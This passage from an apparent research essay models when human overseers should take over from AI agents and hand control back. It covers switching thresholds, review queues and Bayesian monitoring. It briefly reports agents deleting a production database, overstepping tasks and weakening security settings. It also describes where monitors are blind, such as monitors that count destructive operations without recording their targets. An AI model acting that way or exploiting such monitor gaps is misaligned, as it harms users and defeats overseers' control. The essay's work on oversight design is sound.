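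The later decisions matter because they let the overseer be selective. At the optimal threshold of 16, a permanent takeover would save $33, more than three times its cost. Ly Vath and Pham found that, in their model, the best threshold lies beyond break-even when only one direction of switching is ever worthwhile. Xia and Yao (2026) prove the same result for a different model in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*.

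### What happens with a single threshold

Suppose the overseer instead uses a single threshold at 10, with the human in control above it and the agent below. Once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely many times in any interval that follows, however short. The number of handoffs therefore depends only on how often the overseer looks. Starting from *X* = 10, an overseer who looks once a minute makes four or five handoffs in the first hour on average. One who looks once a second makes about 38, which cost about $340, to avoid harm that can never exceed $20 in an hour. With continuous monitoring, the cost has no limit. With thresholds at 16 and 4, a handoff happens once every 15 hours on average.

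Measurement errors cause the same trouble even when the true risk is steady. *Eureka* (2026) describes an AI system for scientific work that can either run a task in a generic way or promote it to a dedicated "Macro-Agent". The system decides using running estimates of the cost and the remaining work. If promotion and demotion share one threshold, small errors in these estimates can make the system flip back and forth, so *Eureka* uses two thresholds and derives a bound on the number of switches. The bound exists because, if the estimate is never wrong by more than *e*, the true value must move by at least the gap between the thresholds minus 2*e* before the system can switch back, which gives no protection if the gap is smaller than 2*e*.

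Some current robot control systems also have two thresholds. *Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a fast model moves a robot's arms and estimates its own probability of success before each short sequence of movements. When the estimate falls below a threshold, a slower agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes over and keeps control until the estimate rises to 0.05 above that threshold. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, one fast model succeeded 39.8% of the time by itself and 74.5% of the time when the slower agent handled 30% of the sequences. Using the slower agent throughout raised success to 88.4%, but an episode then took 95 seconds instead of 31.

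Li and colleagues set the thresholds to keep the slower agent's share of the work at 30%. The gap of 0.05 between them is a fixed setting, not derived from the cost of a handoff. Their system also solves a practical problem that the illustration leaves out: before handing control back, an overseer needs to know how risky the agent would be if it had control. After each action by the slower agent, the fast model proposes its next movements, and the system scores the proposal before deciding whether to carry it out.

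*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* also has separate conditions for taking and keeping control. The model's takeover threshold depends partly on the person, so an attentive human who is more inclined to step in takes over at a smaller cost advantage.

### Why cheap handoffs still need a gap

Under the formula for *b*, the gap between the thresholds is proportional to the cube root of the handoff cost. The overseer therefore has to cut that cost to an eighth to halve the gap.

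| Cost of a handoff | Human takes over at | Human hands back at |
|---|---|---|
| $41.67 | 20 | 0 |
| $9 | 16 | 4 |
| $1.125 | 13 | 7 |
| $0.009 | 10.6 | 9.4 |

A handoff that costs less than a cent still requires a gap of 1.2 dollars per hour. The gap is even less sensitive to cost than the best interval in the rollback problem, which depended on the square root of the rollback cost.

The cube comes from multiplying a time by a rate. *X* takes roughly *b*²/σ² hours to travel a distance *b*, and meanwhile the wrong party may be in control, at an extra loss of up to *b* per hour. The loss from tolerating the wrong party is therefore of the order of *b*³/σ², and at the best threshold it is proportional to *K*. The same reasoning shows why the gap widens with the variance, doubling when the variance increases eightfold. If *X* fluctuates more, a high reading is likely to reverse sooner, so the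 overseer should wait for a higher reading before taking over.

Economists already knew that small costs can have large effects of this kind. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it, while the price of its product follows a random walk. The solution has two trigger prices. The firm enters only at a price above its variable cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leaves only at a price below its variable cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Dixit treats the idle firm and the active firm as options on each other, since the owner of either has the right to turn it into the other. In numerical solutions, the hysteresis was significant even when the entry and exit costs were small, as expected from a cube-root law.

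De Lataillade and colleagues derived the same cube root for their trader, with a signal that predicts price changes in place of *y*. They also worked out two cases in which the cube root fails.

In the first case, the signal moves a long way between decisions. The cube-root formula assumes that the overseer catches *X* exactly at the threshold, but one who checks only occasionally will often find it far beyond. The trader's best threshold then levels off while the one given by the formula keeps rising, so a trader who follows the formula waits too long. In the simulations, the continuous-time solution was already drifting from the true optimum when the threshold was about nine typical steps away. In the illustration, an overseer who checks once an hour has a threshold only one and a half typical steps from the middle, and should take over below 16.

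The other exception is when the signal tends to return to normal by itself. This matters for AI agents, which often correct their own errors. Suppose that *X* is pulled back towards 10, so that without noise half of any excess would disappear in about 1.4 hours. Under de Lataillade and colleagues' exact equation for this case, *b* is about 7.3, so the human takes over at 17.3 and hands back at 2.7. The human should therefore let the signal rise further before overriding an agent that tends to recover. If the pull is very strong compared with the noise, the naive rule becomes correct, because a trader who passes up one opportunity can't expect a much better one.

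### When the two thresholds disappear

At a handoff cost of $41.67, the thresholds reach the limits of *X*. Above that cost it is best never to switch. The agent at its worst does harm at twice the cost of human control, but bad periods end too soon for a takeover to recover the handoff cost. A permanent takeover at a harm rate of 20 would save $41.67 on average before the handoff cost, so a more expensive handoff would lose money. The option to hand back later does not help, because handing back costs the same amount again.

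Xia and Yao generalize this test to a model where the choice of mode also changes how the state moves. Their example is a firm that advertises at high or low intensity. Customer goodwill fluctuates around a level that depends on the intensity, much as the quality of a codebase may settle at one level under an agent and at another under a human. The subtraction that solved the illustration no longer works, because the two value functions now satisfy different equations. But the form of the best rule still depends on one comparison. For every state, they compute how much more the firm would earn by staying permanently in the high mode than in the low mode, and they compare this difference with the two switching costs.

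Two thresholds are best if switching permanently one way would be profitable at some states and switching permanently the other way would be profitable at others. If only one direction would ever be profitable, the firm switches at most once. If neither switch would ever cover its cost, the firm stays in its starting mode. The low mode can also be so much better at every state that the firm switches to it immediately and stays there. Xia and Yao prove that, when revenue is proportional to goodwill, the thresholds exist and are unique whenever the rule needs them.

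If a human has to spend a day preparing the work before the agent can continue, it may be worth taking over at high risk but never worth handing control back. Switching is then one-way, since the human keeps control after the first override, and the switching problem becomes a stopping problem.

### When a threshold on risk is the right rule

The illustration assumed a great deal, and it is worth asking which assumptions make a threshold rule correct. The proof by de Lataillade and colleagues answers this for problems in which the choice of mode doesn't affect the state. Suppose the overseer looks every Δ hours. Let *a*(*x*) be the advantage of having the human in control until the next look instead of the agent, with all later decisions made well. In the notation of the illustration, their equation becomes

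$$a(x)=(x-c)\,\Delta+\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{K,\max\{-K,\,a(X_\Delta)\}\}\big].$$

The first term is the saving before the next look. The second is the advantage that remains afterwards, which counts for at most *K*. If the advantage at the next look is greater than *K*, the overseer would take over then anyway, so having the human already in place saves only the cost of that handoff. The advantage also never counts for less than −*K*, because the overseer could hand control back to the agent at the same cost.

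The human should take over when *a*(*x*) is at least *K* and hand back control when it is at most −*K*. This rule holds for any agent, but *a*(*x*) is hard to calculate and risk is easier to measure. The overseer can use thresholds on risk instead if *a*(*x*) rises with *x*, because it then crosses each of the two levels at most once. For *a*(*x*) to rise with *x*, it is enough that the immediate saving from human control rises with risk, though not necessarily in a straight line, and that a higher risk now makes a higher risk at the next look more likely. De Lataillade and colleagues also require that the current signal contains everything the past can reveal about the next one.

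Often one number is not enough to describe the state. *Exact optimal stopping for multidimensional linear switching diffusions* (2021) solves a stopping problem with two state variables and several background regimes, where the best boundary is a different curve for each regime. For nearly every overseer, the time left is a second variable. In the illustration, a takeover can save at most $10 per hour, so with less than 54 minutes remaining it cannot recover its $9 cost, even at a harm rate of 20. With weeks remaining, the right threshold is close to 16. A single fixed risk level would therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

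A handoff cost that grows with the risk causes a different problem. Suppose a takeover still costs $9 at harm rates up to 17 but $20 above that, because the human then has much more to sort out. An overseer who has watched from the start takes over at 16, as before. An overseer who first looks when the rate is 18 should leave the agent alone until it falls back to 17. On top of the cost of human control, waiting costs an average of $11.73, including the later takeover and the extra harm in the meantime, while taking over immediately costs $20. The overseer should wait below 16 and above 17, and intervene in between. Bayraktar and Egami (2007), in *On the One-Dimensional Optimal Switching Problem*, allow switching costs to depend on the state, and in one of their examples a change in these costs splits the continuation region, where waiting is optimal, into separate pieces in the same way.

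An overseer who always starts from low risk and sees every movement would never notice the split. *Threshold Strategies in Optimal Stopping Problem for Diffusion Processes and Free-Boundary Problem* (2013) points out that stopping when the process first crosses a threshold can be optimal even when the continuation region isn't simply everything below that threshold. The difference matters when the agent's risk can jump or the overseer arrives late.

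A threshold also fails when a takeover at high risk comes too late to help. After the Replit agent had deleted the production database, any measure of harm would have been at its peak, but taking control then could not undo the deletion. In such cases, the advantage of a takeover rises with the risk and then falls. *Optimal Entry to an Irreversible Investment Plan with Non Convex Costs* (2016) analyses an investor whose immediate gain from acting changes sign more than once as the state moves. The set of states in which the investor should act can then split in two. But if one of the stretches in which acting yields a gain is short, or the gain within it is small, the investor does better to wait through it, and a single boundary remains. When the set does split, an overseer who relies on a risk threshold will take over in some states where doing so no longer helps.

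## How much risk remains when the overseer intervenes less often?

Making fewer handoffs reduces handoff costs but leaves the wrong party in control for longer. We can calculate this tradeoff exactly in the two-threshold illustration. There, human control costs *c* = 10 dollars per hour, and the harm the agent would do moves randomly between *c* − *L* and *c* + *L*, with *L* = 10. The human takes over when the harm rises to *c* + *b* and hands control back when it falls to *c* − *b*.

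After a takeover the harm rate has to fall by 2*b* before the hand-back, and on the way it may wander up to its limit of 20 and turn round. Let *u*(*y*) be the expected time until the hand-back when the harm rate is 10 + *y*. It satisfies ½σ²*u*″ = −1, with *u* = 0 at the lower threshold and *u*′ = 0 at the upper limit, and solving this gives an average of 4*Lb*/σ² hours. The journey back up takes just as long, so handoffs occur at the rate

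$$f=\frac{\sigma^2}{4Lb}.$$

Over a long period the harm rate spends equal time at every level between 0 and 20. If handoffs were free, the right party would always be in control, at an average cost of $7.50 per hour. With two thresholds, the wrong party is sometimes in control between them. At a harm rate of 10 + *y*, with *y* between 0 and *b*, the agent is still in control a fraction (*b* − *y*)/2*b* of the time, and it then costs *y* more than the human would. The same happens in reverse below 10. Averaged over all levels, the added loss per hour is

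$$\frac{b^2}{12L}=\frac{\sigma^4}{192\,L^3f^2}.$$

For a handoff cost of $9, the best *b* was 6. Handoffs then occur every 15 hours on average, which adds a loss of $0.30 per hour and handoff costs of $0.60 per hour. Adding these to the $7.50 gives the earlier total of $8.40. The handoff term is the fixed cost divided by the average time between handoffs. *Long-Term Average Impulse and Singular Control of a Growth Model* (2026) derives the same term in a different problem using a renewal argument, which divides the expected result of one cycle by the cycle's expected length.

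| Average time between handoffs | Human takes over at / hands back at | Added loss per hour | Handoff cost that makes this rule best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 12 / 8 | $0.03 | $0.33 |
| 10 hours | 14 / 6 | $0.13 | $2.67 |
| 15 hours | 16 / 4 | $0.30 | $9.00 |
| 20 hours | 18 / 2 | $0.53 | $21.33 |
| 25 hours | 20 / 0 | $0.83 | $41.67 |

Going from a handoff every ten hours to one every twenty quadruples the added loss. In the rollback problem, the remaining harm was *a*/2*f* per hour, so halving the frequency only doubles it. The exponents differ because a wider gap between the thresholds leaves the wrong party in control for a larger share of the time and also increases the loss per hour during that time. Less frequent rollbacks increase only the hourly harm, since the flaws are always building up.

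In the rollback problem, the overseer should spend as much on rollbacks as the remaining harm costs, but here it should spend twice as much on handoffs as the added loss costs. Spending $0.60 on handoffs with an added loss of $0.30 meets this condition. If the overseer spends less than twice the added loss, it is intervening too rarely.

### Residual risk at the same frequency

The overseer can bring the remaining harm as close to zero as it likes with frequent rollbacks, but not with frequent handoffs, because even when handoffs are free, the agent does some harm while it is the better choice. In every row of the table the human works half the time, which costs $5 per hour, so all of the added loss is harm. The *residual risk*, the expected harm that remains, is $2.50 per hour plus that added loss, or $2.80 per hour with a handoff every 15 hours. Without overrides, the agent does $10 of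 harm per hour.

The overseer can lower the residual risk without making more handoffs by lowering both thresholds equally, because the average frequency of handoffs depends only on the size of the gap between them. Suppose the human takes over at 14 and hands back at 2, instead of at 16 and 4. Handoffs still come every 15 hours on average, but the harm falls from $2.80 to $1.90 per hour because the human now works 60% of the time. The total cost rises by only ten cents, to $8.50 per hour. Two teams that intervene equally often can therefore carry quite different risks.

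### A cap on interventions works as a price

Organisations often limit interventions directly, for instance because the person on call has other work. Suppose the overseer may make at most one handoff per 20 hours on average. The best thresholds are then 18 and 2, the same as an overseer with no cap would choose if a handoff cost $21.33. If a handoff really costs $9, the cap adds an implicit charge of $12.33. Here the cap raises the total cost only slightly, from $8.40 to $8.48 per hour. A slightly looser cap would save $21.33 in other losses for each extra handoff it allowed, so a manager can use that figure to judge whether more of the overseer's time would be worth paying for.

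Mathematicians call such a price a Lagrange multiplier. *A unifying computations of Whittle's Index for Markovian bandits* (2019) describes the same two ways to limit the number of impulses: setting a lump cost for each one or constraining their average number. In *Primal-dual programs for the constrained optimal impulse control*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2025) prove that, under suitable conditions, replacing the constraints with prices does not change the optimal value. Their theorem does not cover the illustration, because it assumes discounted costs and a system that moves deterministically between impulses, but the formulas above confirm the result for the illustration directly.

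Under Piunovskiy and Zhang's theorem, the best plan with *J* constraints may be a random mixture of up to *J* + 1 rules. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) has a simple case, in which a transmitter may send updates only a limited share of the time. The transmitter's best rule is either a single threshold or a random choice between two neighbouring thresholds.

In the illustration, the overseer has to mix policies when the cap allows fewer than one handoff per 25 hours, because the thresholds are then at the limits of the harm rate and can't move further apart. To average one handoff per 50 hours, the overseer can pick half of a large set of long tasks at random, use thresholds of 20 and 0 on those, and leave the agent alone on the rest. The average cost, excluding handoffs, is $9.17 per hour. This is optimal on average, but it would be hard to defend to the owner of a task that was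 randomly left without oversight.

A strict quota, such as three handoffs a day, makes the problem harder than a cap on the average does. The state must include the number of handoffs left, and the value of saving one depends on how long remains until the quota renews.

### Averages and rare disasters

All these figures are averages, which can hide the rare, large losses an overseer fears most. Suppose that under one rule every task loses $30, while under another, 999 tasks in a thousand lose $10 and the remaining one loses $20,010. The average loss is $30 in both cases, so the rules are equally good under the theory so far, but a company that could not survive a $20,010 loss would prefer the first.

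*Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) describes two common measures of tail risk. *Value-at-risk* is a quantile, such as the loss that only 1% of tasks exceed. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss within that worst 1%. In the example, value-at-risk is $30 for the first rule and $10 for the second, so the second looks safer by this measure even though it is the rule with the disaster. CVaR is $30 for the first rule and $2,010 for the second, because a tenth of the second rule's worst 1% of tasks are disasters.

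Using CVaR in a switching problem is harder than using an average, because CVaR is time-inconsistent. In the morning, an overseer plans for the worst 1% of all the ways the day could go. By noon some of those are no longer possible, and the worst 1% of what remains may call for a different plan. The Bellman equation assumes that the best plan for the afternoon stays the best one when the afternoon comes. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* gets round this by splitting the problem in two, using the fact that for a total loss *C* and a tail of probability *p*,

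$$\text{CVaR}(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\tfrac1p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed cutoff *z*, minimizing the expectation is an ordinary control problem, and an outer search then finds the best *z*. In the example, *z* = 10 gives 10 + (0.001 × 20,000)/0.01, or 2,010. This method needs an extra state variable, the loss so far, which the overseer has to track because it determines how close the task is to the cutoff.

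In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for language-model agents that keeps such a running total, with one risk budget for the whole task. Before each step, the monitor samples possible outcomes, averages their harm with extra weight on the worst, and checks whether the result fits within the remaining budget. A risky early step therefore makes the monitor stricter later. With an agent based on Llama3-70B, attacks that hide instructions in the material the agent reads succeeded 13.95% of the time, compared with 45.5% without a defence and 34.5% with the best alternative. These figures compare whole defences, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from giving the worst outcomes extra weight.

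A simpler idea is to keep optimizing the average and raise the penalty for disasters. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, found that this failed when they trained agents rather than overseers. Their tasks were harmless requests with an occasional hidden hazard, which the agent could find with a small extra check. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of the hazardous cases before training. Ordinary training on the average reward raised this to 86.3%, and a version with a Lagrange multiplier raised it to 91.4%. Training on a measure that weights the worst attempts exponentially reduced it to zero. On their other benchmark, agents trained with the same method still caused harm in 66.5% of hazardous cases.

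Part of the reason is peculiar to the training method, which rescales the rewards within each group of attempts and so cancels most of any increase in the penalty. An overseer who minimises expected cost directly does not have this problem, since doubling the cost of a disaster doubles its weight. The exponential measure has an advantage for overseers too. For a total loss *C* and a degree of caution γ it is

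$$\frac1\gamma\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big],$$

and without discounting, past losses multiply every option's expectation by the same factor. They drop out of the comparison, so the overseer needs no running total and the plan stays consistent.

Hard limits on the harm rate are blunter, and they suit actions that nobody can undo. If a company forbids the agent to be in control at any harm rate above 14, and each handoff costs $9, the best hand-back threshold is about 3.8, handoffs come every 12.7 hours, and the total cost rises only to $8.45 per hour. But the limit can conflict with a cap on how often handoffs occur. If the human must take over at 14 and the harm rate can't fall below 0, even the widest possible gap between the two thresholds gives a handoff every 17.5 hours, which breaks a cap of one per 20 hours. The overseer can then obey both only by keeping the human in control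 throughout some tasks, which requires a human with enough free time.

Whichever measure the overseer chooses, the risk of rare disasters is hard to estimate. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that each run of a language-model workflow takes several model calls, and proposes using the calls on the steps whose uncertainty most affects the tail estimate.

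### When reviewers are scarce

In the illustration a handoff always costs $9. Where a few people oversee many agents, the cost depends on how busy they are, because every task that one agent sends for review delays the others. Wang and Rachev (2026) model this with a queue in *Operating Imperfect AI*. Tasks arrive at random, each with a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. The system either automates a task, letting the AI's decision stand, or escalates it to a team of reviewers. It makes this choice once per task, so there is no hand-back. The AI's reliability θ also drifts between regimes, and in a worse regime the same score means a higher expected cost of error.

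The best rule escalates a task when

$$c_{\text{auto}}(s,\theta)\;\ge\;c_h+V(q+1,\theta)-V(q,\theta).$$

The left side is the expected cost of automating the task. On the right, $c_h$ is the fee for a review, and *V* is the value function when *q* tasks are waiting or under review, so the difference is the cost of making the queue one task longer. This difference acts as a price for the reviewers' time, like the one a cap implies, but it changes from minute to minute. Wang and Rachev show that it rises with the backlog, so a task has to be riskier for the system to escalate it when reviewers are busier.

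Their simulation shows why the queue matters. It models content moderation over 10,000 minutes, with ten tasks arriving per minute and most risk scores low. Automating a task with risk score *s* costs 50*s*² in the normal regime and 100*s*² during drift, which takes up a fifth of the time. A review costs 2, and each task in the queue costs 0.5 per minute. Five reviewers handle 1.2 tasks per minute each, or 6 in total (Wang and Rachev give the total as 7.5). In the normal regime, an overseer who ignored the queue would escalate every task with a score above 0.2, because automating it would cost more than reviewing it. Reviewers would then receive about 6.6 tasks per minute, more than they can handle.

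Suppose the organisation sets a safety limit on the expected error cost of automated tasks. This limit determines the highest threshold allowed in each regime, and every task above that threshold must go to a reviewer. Wang and Rachev prove that if these tasks arrive faster on average than the reviewers can handle them, any policy either breaks the safety limit or lets the queue grow without end.

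With the simulation's figures, reviewing every task above 0.3 in normal conditions and above 0.2 during drift sends the team an average of 4.7 tasks per minute. The team can handle this, although the queue grows while the drift lasts. Lowering the thresholds to 0.2 and 0.14 raises the average to 6.8. No escalation rule can then keep the system both safe and stable, so the organisation has to hire more reviewers or take on fewer tasks.

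The simulation compared three rules:

| Rule | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

If the reported results are right, adjusting the threshold to the queue brings nearly all of the saving, and adjusting it to drift as well nearly halves the severe errors. But the fixed threshold is a weak baseline. Wang and Rachev say it causes massive queues, yet its average queue of 0.22 means that the five reviewers were idle more than 95% of the time, and its cost is close to the 64 per minute of automating everything. Under the stated parameters, the standard formula for a five-server queue gives a cost of about 23 per minute for a fixed threshold of 0.3. That is lower than the cost reported for the optimal rule,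 which no fixed threshold should be able to beat, so the table is inconsistent with the stated parameters. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how much an overseer saves by watching the queue, though the argument for a threshold that rises with the backlog doesn't depend on it.

The theory is less conclusive about drift, when the AI becomes less reliable. Each unreviewed task is then more dangerous, which is a reason to escalate more. But more escalations are also on their way, which makes each place in the queue more valuable and is a reason to escalate less. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls during drift only by assuming that the first effect is larger: the smallest rise in the cost of automating, over all scores, must be at least the largest rise in the value of a place in the queue. This assumption depends on the value function, which is unknown until the problem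 is solved. Their simulation probably violates it. The costs 50*s*² and 100*s*² are equal at *s* = 0, so the smallest rise is zero, and the assumption would hold only if drift never raised the value of a place in the queue. The threshold they computed does fall during drift, but the theorem does not explain why.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach the same conclusion about backlogs from a separate model, in which reviewers under pressure rationally check fewer of the AI's outputs. But in this model undetected errors return to the same team as repair work, so letting more tasks through shortens the queue at first but may lengthen it later. AI assistance can stabilise an overloaded team only if review plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the work by hand, and the AI handles a large enough share of the tasks.

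They also show that the average time per task is a poor guide to delay. If tasks arrive at random at a rate λ, and a single team needs an average time *m* for each, with an average squared time *Q*, the average wait is

$$\frac{\lambda Q}{2(1-\lambda m)}.$$

Suppose four tasks arrive per hour and each takes exactly 12 minutes by hand. The average wait is 24 minutes. With an AI's help, a task takes 6 minutes, but one in twenty needs another 100 minutes of repair. The average time per task falls to 11 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 75 because a few long repairs delay everything behind them. An overseer who plans capacity from average task times will therefore find the reviewers far less available than expected.

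Demand for review can also outgrow any fixed team. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that when demand grows at a steady compound rate and capacity does not, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of requests that reach a reviewer shrinks at the same rate. If agents' requests double every year, the reviewed share has to halve every year. The paper suggests regulating admission to review with something like a congestion charge.

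Wang and Rachev's model has only two options, so when the review queue is long, riskier tasks go ahead without review. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, instead denies a request if no reviewer can reach it before the action becomes irreversible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the agents down, pausing the low-priority ones or adding reviewers. Pausing an agent loses work, but that loss is often small compared with the harm from a risky action that nobody checked. A rule that could also pause tasks would not have to become more permissive when reviewers are busy, as long as the paused tasks can wait.

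### How often people intervene in practice

Users of coding agents intervene far more often than once every 15 hours, though most of their interventions are small. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, a little below the 5% to 9% that Anthropic found among newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. In another 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then objected, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. Half of the turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 20 seconds, so waiting for the end of a turn usually adds little delay. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

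People intervene less with agents that work in the background. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 sets of code changes that GitHub's agent proposed. No human intervened in 58% of them, and when someone did, the median was two rounds of exchange with the agent.

Most interventions seem to concern wasted work more than danger. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). We can therefore learn little from these rates about how people guard against rare disasters.

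Permission prompts are meant to let users stop an agent before it acts, but users approve 97% of them in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when asked about the work as a whole. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Agent developers have responded by asking humans much less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second AI agent that decides on permission requests in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex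 found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

That figure measures frequency, not the remaining risk. Trębacz and colleagues note that ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test this, so they also used synthetic cases. The reviewing agent denied 90.3% of the cases in which the agent under review overstepped its task, for example by making an irreversible change or weakening security settings. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API appear irreversible. A hard rule that sent only those actions to a human would stop an agent about once every 125 actions, compared with once every 14 under manual approval in OpenAI's sample.

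There is some evidence that fewer prompts can go with less harm. Anthropic had a model grade the damage in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those where the automatic classifier decided. Users chose their own mode, and the flagged sessions are a small and unusual selection, so the difference may partly reflect who uses which mode. In the illustration, widening the gap to reduce handoffs always increased the added loss, but there every takeover put a reliable human in control. Someone who clicks "approve" after they have stopped reading does not provide that control, so removing the prompt may barely reduce safety.

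## What if the overseer cannot see that the agent has gone wrong?

In the two-threshold illustration, the overseer could read the agent's harm rate at every moment. A real overseer more often sees only flags from a monitor that misses some bad steps and flags some good ones. Control theorists handle this by replacing the hidden state with the overseer's belief that the agent has gone wrong. The overseer can calculate the next belief from the current one and the next flag, without the rest of the record. The earlier theory then applies with the belief as the state, so the intervention region becomes a range of beliefs and the rule becomes a threshold. An overseer who works from a belief can't do better than one who sees the state, but some of the theorems discussed later limit how much worse it does.

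### Updating the belief

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and then stays off track until someone intervenes. A monitor flags 80% of the steps an off-track agent takes and 5% of the steps an on-track agent takes. The overseer first allows for a new fault, which moves a belief *p* to

$$\tilde p=p+0.01\,(1-p).$$

If the monitor flags the step, Bayes' rule then gives

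$$p'=\frac{0.8\,\tilde p}{0.8\,\tilde p+0.05\,(1-\tilde p)}.$$

If the monitor is silent, 0.2 replaces 0.8 and 0.95 replaces 0.05. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the same update for any kind of observation.

If the overseer's belief that the agent is off track starts at zero, one flag raises it only to 14%, because on-track steps are much more common than off-track ones. In 10,000 first steps, the agent goes off track 100 times and the monitor flags 80 of these, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 on-track steps. A second flag in a row raises the belief to 73.5%. If the monitor doesn't flag the second step, the belief falls to 3.5%.

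Alarms from real monitors can be weak evidence too. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors were raised on safe runs.

The update depends on two assumptions. One is that faults persist, although agents often recover. If an off-track agent has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, two flags in a row give a belief of 69%, so this matters little here. The assumption that each flag is independent evidence matters far more. Suppose an unusual file triggered the first flag and the agent is still working on that file, so that the monitor would flag the next good step half the time. The second flag then raises the belief only to 22%. (Errors may also come in clusters, which this update ignores.)

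Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee show that if *N* monitors each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\Big).$$

If the correlation between monitors is 0.5, adding more of them can never do better than two independent monitors. Five monitors that all read the same log may therefore be little better than one.

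### How high the belief should be

Suppose a takeover always loses 5 units of value but saves 20 if the agent is off track. If the overseer had to decide now, once and for all, a takeover would be worthwhile whenever its belief *p* that the agent is off track is above 25%, because 20*p* would then exceed 5.

An overseer who can look again should usually wait for a higher belief. Suppose the off-track agent does 2 of harm per step, and the task has a 10% chance of ending after each step, so the expected harm still to come is always 20. Leave aside faults that have not yet begun. At a belief of 50%, taking over now gains 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5 on average. The overseer could instead wait one step and take over only if the monitor flags it. That gains

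$$0.9\times(0.5\times0.8\times15-0.5\times0.05\times5)\approx5.3,$$

so waiting is better even at twice the one-shot threshold. Solving the Bellman equation for these numbers puts the best threshold at about 71%. In the example above, one flag would not justify a takeover, but two in a row would.

The overseer should compare taking over now with waiting one more step, whereas the one-shot calculation compares taking over with never taking over. Waiting gives the overseer another observation and adds only 2 to the harm if the agent is off track. The threshold can't fall below 25%, because never taking over is always an option. It is exactly 25% if all 20 of the harm would come in the next step, because another observation would then arrive too late. The overseer should therefore wait for less evidence when an off-track agent would do its damage faster.

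Nagaraj and Lee describe the same boundary for AI agents in finance. Their agent switches between a benign and a violating regime. Nobody observes the regime directly, but several monitors take noisy readings of it at intervals. The agent runs freely until the estimated probability that it is in the violating regime crosses a threshold, and the overseer then reviews, throttles or rolls back its work. The boundary depends on the relative costs of these interventions. Nagaraj and Lee present this part as standard supporting structure from impulse control, not as their own contribution.

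The more original results concern what the monitors can observe. Some faults never change the overseer's belief that the agent has gone wrong. Suppose every monitor of a coding agent counts destructive operations but none records their targets. If the agent performs these operations at the same rate but moves from a scratch branch to the main one, the readings don't change and the belief never reaches any threshold above its starting point. More monitors of the same type would not help, but one that records targets would.

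### False alarms against delay

Albert Shiryaev posed the general problem in the 1960s. A change happens at an unknown time ν, and the observer, who sees only noisy data, raises an alarm at a time *T*. Shiryaev's *quickest detection* problem is to minimise

$$P(T<\nu)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(T-\nu,\,0)\big].$$

The first term is the probability of a false alarm and the second is the average delay, where λ sets how much each step of delay counts. Shiryaev proved that if the change is equally likely to begin at every step, the best rule is to raise the alarm when the belief reaches a fixed threshold. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the exact solution comes from treating detection as a stochastic control problem.

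The threshold also limits the share of alarms that are false. If the overseer raises the alarm only when it is at least 95% sure that the agent has gone wrong, and its beliefs are accurate, then at most 5% of alarms are false. Reaching 95% with the monitor above takes three flags in a row, one more than the 71% threshold requires.

Making false alarms rarer lengthens the delay, but only slowly. When false alarms are rare, Halme and Koivunen's lower bound on the worst-case average delay is about (log γ)/*I* steps, where γ is the average number of steps between false alarms on a healthy run and *I* is the average evidence per step after the change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For this monitor *I* is 1.91, so one false alarm per thousand steps implies a delay of about 3.6 steps, and one per million implies about 7.2. The quality of the monitor matters much more. If this one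 caught 30% of bad steps instead of 80%, the delay at one false alarm per thousand steps would be about 21 steps.

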